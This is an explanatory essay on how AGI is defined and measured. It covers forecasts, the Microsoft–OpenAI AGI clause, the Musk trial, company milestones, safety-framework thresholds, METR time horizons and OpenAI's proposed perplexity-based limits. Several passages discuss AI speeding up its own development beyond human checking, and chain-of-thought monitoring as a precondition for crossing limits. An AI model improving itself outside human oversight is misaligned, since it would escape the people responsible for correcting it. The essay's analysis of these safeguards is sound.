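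| Ajeya Cotra's model, based on computing power | AI transforms the economy or society | 2020 | About 2050 |

The average of the four dates falls in the early 2060s, but none of the four forecasts is for that period. The forecasts also come from different years, and Cotra later moved hers earlier. The Metaculus date is early partly because the site needs a result it can check, so it uses a narrower and easier target than most definitions of AGI.

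Comparing each forecast with its own earlier versions is more reasonable. Sarma and colleagues find that dates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models, and they treat this agreement between methods as a meaningful signal. The signal is weaker over a longer period, because the AI Impacts date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier.

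Even this review mixes up definitions. One chapter defines high-level machine intelligence using the second definition in the list, which comes from an older survey, but attaches the AI Impacts dates to it. The older definition, doing most jobs as well as a typical person, is a much lower bar than the AI Impacts one, doing every task better and more cheaply. The summary also says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore adoption. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers checked it. Anyone quoting a date from the review should check the wording of the original question.

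Better definitions would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, asked experts how likely AI was by 2040 to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. People can understand that question without a theory of intelligence, so most of the gap is probably real disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

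### Which forecasts could be scored

The Millennium Prize question also shows how a precise forecast can be checked against a clear result. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the average forecast was that AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, one of those problems, came in September 2026.

Forecasts of narrow milestones have not always been too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 2016 AI Impacts survey some six years later and found that the 352 researchers who answered it had judged the pace of its 32 specific milestones about right. AI still could not do some of the tasks, such as folding laundry.

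Todd's more recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), covers 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

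Todd could score these forecasts because they named a quantity and a date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. People can still argue about whether the benchmark is good or how to annualise revenue, but they can look up the numbers.

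AGI forecasts usually lack such a number. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Dario Amodei had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". It did come that year by Brockman's personal standard, but there was not enough evidence that it had by ARC Prize's definition. Because of the word "could", the forecast would have been defensible even if no AI company had released anything that year. Forecasters can make AGI scorable only by replacing it with a list of conditions, as Metaculus does and as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet, and the score then applies to those conditions rather than to AGI itself.

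Todd's results give some reason to take company leaders' forecasts of benchmark scores seriously. They are much weaker evidence for trusting the leaders' AGI dates over academics' dates, because a leader who is right about how fast models improve may still set a lower bar for AGI than an academic does.

### The missing survey of company staff

Surveys of researchers include some people who work for AI companies. About 90 respondents to the AAAI survey (19%) worked in corporate research, though not necessarily at AI companies. AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading venues, so it would have missed staff whose employers keep their work secret.

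The closest thing to a survey of developers' staff is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), which received responses from 51 of the 92 experts it invited from AGI companies, academia and civil society. It asked how far they agreed with 50 statements about the safety practices AGI companies should follow, and described AGI as systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The results don't show whether staff at different companies would apply that description in the same way.

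No published survey appears to have asked staff at AI companies how they define AGI. A useful survey would show engineers and managers at several developers the same test results for one system, then ask whether it qualified as AGI and, if not, which missing ability would change their minds. Their answers might well differ as much within a company as between companies, given that three OpenAI executives described progress towards AGI in three different ways.

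In autumn 2023 Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, canvassed experts on whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. The 231 who answered split almost evenly. A "no" could mean either that AGI would not exist by then or that it would exist but experts would still disagree about it.

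## AGI as a term in contracts and in court

From 2019 to 2026, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI contained the AGI clause, which made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft therefore had much to lose from a disagreement over what AGI meant, unlike a researcher answering a survey.

The history of the clause shows how two companies act when money depends on the definition of AGI. It shows much less about how their researchers use the term day to day, because lawyers write contracts to divide rights, and researchers don't need to consult them when choosing what to work on. Public knowledge of the confidential agreements comes from the companies' announcements, leaks to journalists and testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

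### What Microsoft gave up in 2019

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that under the early agreements Microsoft had no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

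The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used the definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when a system met that definition, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that the board held this power.

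Microsoft probably accepted these terms because AGI looked remote and the deal was small. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that on a visit to OpenAI he saw a robot that could solve a Rubik's cube but nothing that fitted Microsoft's commercial interests. He also testified that Microsoft later invested without expecting profits. Nadella described the early relationship as a loss leader. For OpenAI, the clause protected its mission by letting it sell early products to raise money while keeping AGI itself out of the hands of a company that answers to shareholders.

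Under the clause, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to later technology by declaring AGI. This became more dangerous for Microsoft as it invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In an April 2022 email, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He testified that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

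That gave Microsoft an interest in who sat on the board. When OpenAI's directors briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, Nadella objected to two candidates for a new board. He said in court that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, which the board was free to ignore.

### The $100 billion profit test

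A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to a sum of money. In December 2024 The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were capable of generating the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. There was a maximum because OpenAI capped investors' returns at the time.

Accounts differ on whether a profit target replaced the older definition of AGI. Willison wonders whether AGI had come to mean only $100 billion in profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit target as an addition, so systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

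A profit test has advantages in a contract. Accountants can measure profits, and OpenAI could not have met the target just by announcing that it had achieved AGI. The test also suits the deal, since Microsoft would keep its rights until its investment had paid off in full. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board handing investors a cheque for their capped return and going back to serving humanity. Under the profit test, OpenAI would have had to earn that money before the board could do so.

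The $100 billion profit test does not work as a definition of AGI, because a narrow system could pass it and a general one could fail. If OpenAI built a system that could only design medicines, and sold ten drugs that each made a profit of $1 billion a year for ten years, the total would reach $100 billion. A system that outperformed people at every paid job would not pass if OpenAI gave it away.

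| System | Charter definition alone | Profit alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine designer that earns $100 billion | Not AGI | AGI | Not AGI |
| General system given away free | AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |

Requiring both conditions sensibly excludes the medicine designer from the definition of AGI, but it also excludes the free general system. Microsoft would then keep its rights to the technology the clause was meant to withhold, although an exclusive licence is worth little when everyone else can get the product for free.

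The free system might still qualify under the words "ability to generate", because OpenAI could argue that the system would have earned $100 billion if OpenAI had charged for it. But someone would then have to estimate hypothetical sales, and the two companies could dispute that estimate as easily as they could dispute whether the system is AGI.

Competition creates a more realistic problem, because the official date of AGI could depend largely on how good OpenAI's rivals were. If three companies sold equally good general systems, prices might fall almost to cost. With yearly revenue of $200 billion and costs of $198 billion, OpenAI would need 50 years to earn $100 billion in profit.

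The test was very unlikely to cut short Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. A source told The Information that Microsoft already had access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030. When the test became public, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. If it had earned $20 billion a year from then on, it would have reached the target at the end of 2033.

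The profit target may not have been fixed. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its investment, and a footnote showed an annual increase of 20% starting in 2025, according to GeekWire's account of the testimony. If the profit test rose with investors' maximum returns, four such increases would have raised it from $100 billion to about $207 billion, making the contract's definition of AGI harder to meet each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

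### The 2025 negotiations and an unpublished paper

By mid-2025, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to OODA Loop's digest of the reporting. Nadella had already criticised self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", The Decoder notes. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause, and Fortune reported that it feared a premature declaration.

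That fear is hard to reconcile with the profit test, which a loss-making company could not have met. The reports would be consistent if a declaration by the board and the profit target were separate triggers in the agreements, with different consequences. Outsiders cannot check this without the text of the agreements.

Each company's opinion about AGI matched its interests, because OpenAI had more bargaining power if AGI was near and Microsoft's rights were safer if it was far off. Both opinions may still have been sincere. Anyone who held Nadella's standard of 10% economic growth would have doubted an early declaration of AGI regardless of the contract.

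In June 2025 WIRED reported that an unpublished OpenAI paper on levels of AI capability had become an issue in the company's negotiations with Microsoft. According to TMCnet, the paper defined "Five Levels of AGI", a name that recalls the scale OpenAI had shown its staff in 2024. The paper was sensitive because Microsoft would lose exclusive rights to future models if OpenAI's board formally declared AGI. Publishing such a scale could have weakened either side's position. Low ratings for OpenAI's current models would have made an early declaration look unjustified, while high ratings could have led Microsoft to think OpenAI was preparing to make one.

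OpenAI had made no declaration and remained conciliatory in public. In a joint statement, representatives of the two companies said that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic about building together "for years to come". The statement did not address the definition of AGI. Companies leave papers unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as doubts about their quality, so the paper's absence does not prove that OpenAI suppressed it to help the negotiations. If the paper was held back because of the contract, this is a rare case in which a legal definition affected what researchers could publish.

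### An expert panel to verify AGI

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft, alongside a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Different terms would end at different times:

| Term | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and its exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models | AGI |
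| Revenue share | The panel's verification of AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | The panel's verification of AGI or 2030, whichever came first |
| Limits on the computing power behind any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology | A declaration of AGI |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | 2032, with or without AGI |

Microsoft's largest gain was the licence to 2032, which now covered models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The restructuring also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, so the profit test, as The Information had described it, no longer had a set profit figure.

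OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI early. It owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to The Irish Times. A verified declaration would have ended that obligation, though OpenAI would have spread the payments it already owed over a longer period. But declaring AGI would also have removed the limits on computing power, so Microsoft could have used OpenAI's technology to build an AGI of any size.

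The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI. Under the published terms, it had no role if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it, so the public could not rely on the panel to reveal that AGI had arrived. Microsoft might not have minded an undeclared AGI, because its exclusive rights would have continued.

OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members, its tests or its voting rules. Suppose five experts had to judge the AI in the earlier example of 100 tasks, which qualifies as AGI by number of tasks but not by value. If three experts count tasks and two count value, they would declare it AGI by three votes to two. Replacing one of the three with someone who counts value would reverse the verdict. A contract can work this way because the parties need a binding answer more than one that everybody accepts. Other developers would have had no reason to adopt the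 panel's verdict.

Even the paraphrases in news reports varied. Fortune described OpenAI's public definition as AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. That version excludes physical work and requires AI only to match people.

### Dates and dollar amounts instead of AGI

On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that their contract's definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed, but they abandoned both two months later.

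On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment under which its revenue share payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's announcement has nearly identical wording, and the term AGI appears in neither. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, and The Irish Times reported that the companies had scrapped it.

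The immediate dispute was about cloud computing. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft was concerned that this would breach their contract. Altman and Nadella personally negotiated the changes to the contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider, which probably clears the way for its $50 billion deal with Amazon. It is also winding down the transfer of its most advanced research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's licence and income no longer depend on what OpenAI invents. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said the company gave up exclusivity in return for certainty.

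The Information put the cap on OpenAI's payments at $38 billion, GeekWire reported. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. An accountant can check that total, and the 2030 date doesn't require an expert panel to verify.

The companies changed who would judge AGI, and reportedly added a profit target, but there is no sign that they ever made the capability definition more precise. This does not establish that AGI cannot be defined well enough for a contract, because Microsoft had reason to want the clause gone however well it was worded. Even a perfectly clear trigger would have ended some of Microsoft's rights, and in April 2026 it had something to offer in exchange for protecting them.

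OpenAI's executives can talk about AGI more freely without the clause. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, Microsoft's licence and payments did not depend on whether he was right. A year earlier, OpenAI alone could declare that AGI had been reached, and the same remark would probably have alarmed Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor.

AGI may still be a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Amazon. While the terms were under negotiation, The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Amazon's later filings confirm the listing trigger and include a second, a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition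 Amazon redacted, according to GeekWire. If that event is AGI, Amazon would have five business days to buy its remaining shares, and OpenAI would again have a large financial reason to declare AGI early.

### AGI in Musk's lawsuit

The April amendment came out on the day the trial of Musk's lawsuit opened in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He argued that OpenAI had abandoned its mission of benefiting humanity to enrich its insiders and Microsoft. Jurors could decide whether someone had misused a donation without knowing whether any system was an AGI, though Mint treats OpenAI's interpretation of AGI as central to the allegations, since the mission is about AGI.

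The definitions that came up in the case were loose. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". This omits the charter's references to autonomy and economically valuable work and, read literally, would cover a chess program. The phrase comes from the opening paragraph, where OpenAI's lawyers were summarising the company's mission, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI thinks AGI is.

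Musk testified that AGI is when AI becomes "as smart as any human", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He said this point was close and that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. "Any human" most naturally includes the smartest one, so this standard is much higher than matching a typical adult. Musk did not specify any tasks that AI would have to do to qualify, or any way to check whether it had.

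Other witnesses talked about AGI without relying on a definition. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, recalled that in 2018 the staff did not know what technical path would lead to AGI, or whether a system left running overnight might make itself superintelligent by morning. Nobody would need a panel to confirm AGI that arrived that suddenly, but people could easily disagree about whether a company that built up its lead over years had reached it.

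Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI or whether it had damaged humanity. Her warning did not address the definition of AGI, but it gave the lawyers another reason to keep focusing on the donations and the corporate structure.

The testimony about Microsoft's rights was more precise. Musk's lawyers used Nadella's cross-examination to show that Microsoft had obtained more and more of OpenAI's technology. The AGI terms supported their case because the early agreements had reserved AGI for OpenAI, and the 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft rights to it. Nadella answered that Microsoft had taken a big risk on a fledgling company and was proud to have done so.

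Microsoft's lawyer then asked Altman what rights to AGI Microsoft would have if OpenAI chose not to sell it. Altman replied that Microsoft could commercialise a technology only to the extent that OpenAI did, alone or with other partners. If OpenAI held something back for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get it either, KTVU reported. This rule serves part of the old clause's purpose without requiring anyone to decide whether a system is AGI. It depends instead on OpenAI being willing to hold back a product that might earn a great deal of money.

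On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it. The cut-off dates for his three claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The jurors therefore never weighed the merits of the case, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The merits turned on whether OpenAI's founders misappropriated Musk's donations and broke their promises to him, and the jurors could have answered both questions without deciding what AGI is.

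## The intermediate milestones companies set

AI companies can do most of their work without deciding what AGI is. They set narrower milestones to tell staff how far they have come, organise research, decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and track progress from one model to the next. A milestone set for one of these purposes can be useless for another. For example, a research goal with a date gives engineers a target, but it does not require anyone to strengthen a model's safeguards.

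### OpenAI's five levels

The scale that OpenAI showed its staff in July 2024 has five levels, which Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes:

1. chatbots of the kind already on sale;
2. "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools;
3. agents, which can take actions;
4. AI that helps with invention;
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

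Executives reportedly told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

Goldman noticed that AGI was missing from the list, which left OpenAI free to declare it at any point, whether at Level 4 (when AI helps to invent a cure for cancer), at Level 5, or at a later level it had not yet described. She suspected that the company avoided the word because it alarms people, and that a modest self-assessment suited OpenAI because it suggested the company was neither lagging nor racing, though she was guessing about motives.

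Level 2 is the most precise of the five because it specifies who the AI is compared with and what tools that person gets, though it does not define which problems count as basic. Level 5 is much looser, since an organisation could be a café with three staff or a carmaker with 300,000, and an AI might manage the café years before the carmaker.

The ladder also implies that AI will climb the levels in order. By September 2026 OpenAI had a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which looks like Level 4 work. But GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in a test of operating a computer, which is Level 3 work. A company with such uneven results cannot report its progress as a single level.

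The companies also used different scales. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale grades how well a system performs compared with skilled people, while OpenAI's grades the kind of work it does. An AI that translated better than any human translator would be "superhuman" at a narrow task on the first scale but perhaps still a chatbot on the second. Both companies' lowest level covered the chatbots of the time, but that is little evidence that they would have agreed on the next step.

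OpenAI seems to have gradually stopped using its levels without formally withdrawing them. Altman still preferred levels to the term "AGI" in November 2024, but the paper on "Five Levels of AGI" had not appeared by mid-2025, and that autumn he began to talk about research goals with target dates.

### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

During a livestream in October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He called these objectives the "core thrust of our research program". In a recap, he described the 2028 goal as a "true automated AI researcher", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T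 Compute Push*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned listeners during the livestream not to confuse the proposed system with a human who researches AI.

Altman offered the second target as a replacement for an AGI date. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when asked when AGI would happen, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that OpenAI wanted to have the researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means".

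OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defined "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also said it was making strong progress towards the automated researcher.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports the data that OpenAI published with the claim. The research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents had still contributed less effort than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six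 phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Use grew across these phases between January and August, but agents rarely did high-level planning.

These figures show that researchers rely heavily on agents, but they are weaker evidence that the intern exists, because they measure effort and spending rather than finished work. If a researcher sets four agents on the same problem and throws away three of the answers, the log records four agents' effort for one result. The definition also lacks a success rate, so it covers both a system that completes three out of ten three-day tasks and one that completes nine, though a manager would treat them very differently.

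The intern is still a better milestone than AGI. Its tasks come from one field, it is compared with a skilled researcher, and the time that researcher would need gives a rough measure of a task's difficulty. The 2028 target is harder to define. OpenAI describes a researcher that can work "under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That description would fit a system that needs supervision every hour as well as one that needs it every month, but only the second would come close to automating AI research.

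No other developer has adopted OpenAI's definition of an intern or a researcher. If a rival announced its own research intern, readers could not tell from the two announcements which company was ahead.

### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

Capability thresholds in safety frameworks concern some of the same abilities, but they come with required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three treat automated AI research as a danger because AI that speeds up AI development could outrun the people checking it. The companies revise these documents often, so the table paraphrases the versions in force during 2025:

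| Company | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI dramatically speeds up the growth of effective training compute, which combines more chips with better methods |
| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | AI improves itself, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
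| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Some milestones describe whom the AI could replace, and others describe how much it speeds up research. Suppose that building and running experiments takes 60% of a research project's time, and choosing directions and waiting for chips takes the other 40%. If an AI that does everything a junior remote researcher does makes building and running experiments three times as fast, the project takes 20% + 40% = 60% of the old time, so research is about 1.7 times as fast.

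This AI has crossed Anthropic's first threshold. It has probably crossed OpenAI's, though someone would have to judge what a very good assistant is worth. It has not reached Google DeepMind's example of twice the historical rate. Even if the AI made building and running experiments instantaneous, the project would still take 40% of the old time, which is 2.5 times as fast and half the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's second threshold. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects hard-to-automate work to hold research back as it takes up a larger share of researchers' time, and that computing power may also limit progress.

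The thresholds are better definitions than any company's wording of AGI because they name a point of comparison, such as a junior employee or the pace of progress in a particular period, and some include a number. But it is hard to show that a model has crossed one, because terms like "entry-level" and "substantially" need interpretation, usually by the company that built the model. The thresholds also differ between companies, so the same system can meet one company's threshold and fall short of another's.

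In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's commitment to pause, even if competitors did not, when a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. The revised policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of others from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

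That is a reasonable worry, especially when several companies are close together. But a promise that depends on other companies has little force until they all agree, and they cannot agree to stop at the same point while they describe that point differently. So the revision makes a shared measure more important than when each company promised to act alone.

### Task length and capability scores

METR uses the same test to measure the length of tasks that models from different companies can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, has an AI model attempt each task repeatedly, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes 90% of the tasks that take people half an hour, 50% of those that take five hours and 10% of those that take a week,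 its horizon is five hours.

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at nearly five hours. In a passage that Ftrain reposted, Anthropic warns that this figure describes how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 99.9% of the model's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Users also interrupt the model, and it stops to ask them questions, neither of which happens in METR's tests.

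The trend may be more useful than any single figure. METR first estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the horizon as one of four measures of progress.

Long horizons are difficult to measure because few tasks in the collection are long enough. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 6 to 98 hours, or from most of a working day to more than two weeks of work. Models have advanced a good deal since then, so this estimate is a poor guide to what the strongest ones can do in December 2026.

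*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, points out that the collection has another weakness, because the short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones also demand specialist knowledge, such as how to train a machine-learning model. A longer horizon may therefore reflect better knowledge of machine learning as much as greater persistence. To separate the two, METR would need long tasks that require no expertise and short ones that require a lot.

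METR's measure fixes the tasks, the basis for comparison and the threshold, and an outsider judges the results, so it is more rigorous than any company's definition of AGI. It is also close to being shared, since a five-hour horizon means the same thing for an OpenAI model as for an Anthropic one. But it covers only software tasks and leaves out teaching, nursing and negotiating.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, combining many benchmarks into a single score. It does this with item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to place candidates who took different exams on one scale. Anthropic has its own version. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. Public and internal results overlap little, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

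The index is still informative within one company. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year when Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line, a lead of about five months. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was only one point above the line. A company can use this kind of comparison to look for the acceleration described in its safety threshold, although the comparison doesn't show the cause.

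### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers limit how far AI may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the limits should evolve as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests basing those thresholds on perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests.

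Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Suppose a sentence begins "She put the kettle" and continues "on the stove". Predicting each word in turn, a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability per word. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

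Model B gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/16, the cube root is about 0.40 and the perplexity is about 2.5, so Model B predicts better. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for Model A and 0.92 for Model B. Real models predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They are tested on text that was not in their training data.

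Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had published OpenAI's own figures on November 22. They describe base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the abilities that OpenAI linked to them:

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What OpenAI observed |
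|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known, though Pachocki expects new abilities |

The steps look tiny beside the changes in ability, and Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. That is a serious weakness in a safety limit, because a limit of 0.70 would be a guess that something dangerous lies below it, while a threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon specifies the danger.

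OpenAI has not proposed 0.70 or any other number. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or another program read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI likewise wants the first threshold to depend on how easily people can monitor the models. Altman described the plan as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

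The choice of number would matter soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find from OpenAI's data on 13 models that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Some of the change may be a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, because the test set is small.

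### Comparing perplexity between companies

Perplexity depends on the text and on how a company splits that text into tokens, which limits its use as a shared standard. Its advantage is that it is a single number a computer can calculate without a panel of judges. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size is enough to change the score.

Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. The first company splits the passage into 25 tokens and reports a loss of 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 per token. The second splits it into 20 tokens and reports 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both, which is roughly the fix Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested.

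In the clearest case so far of two developers applying one measure of progress to their own systems, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokens. Suleyman calls it a special case, since other companies don't have OpenAI's data, which comes from its private code. A code test also favours whichever company trains most heavily on similar code.

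Microsoft backed publishing scores, which is a smaller step than accepting a limit. Pachocki's proposal came from one company, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no mention of another developer agreeing to it.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, praised OpenAI for sharing its own, and agreed that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units.

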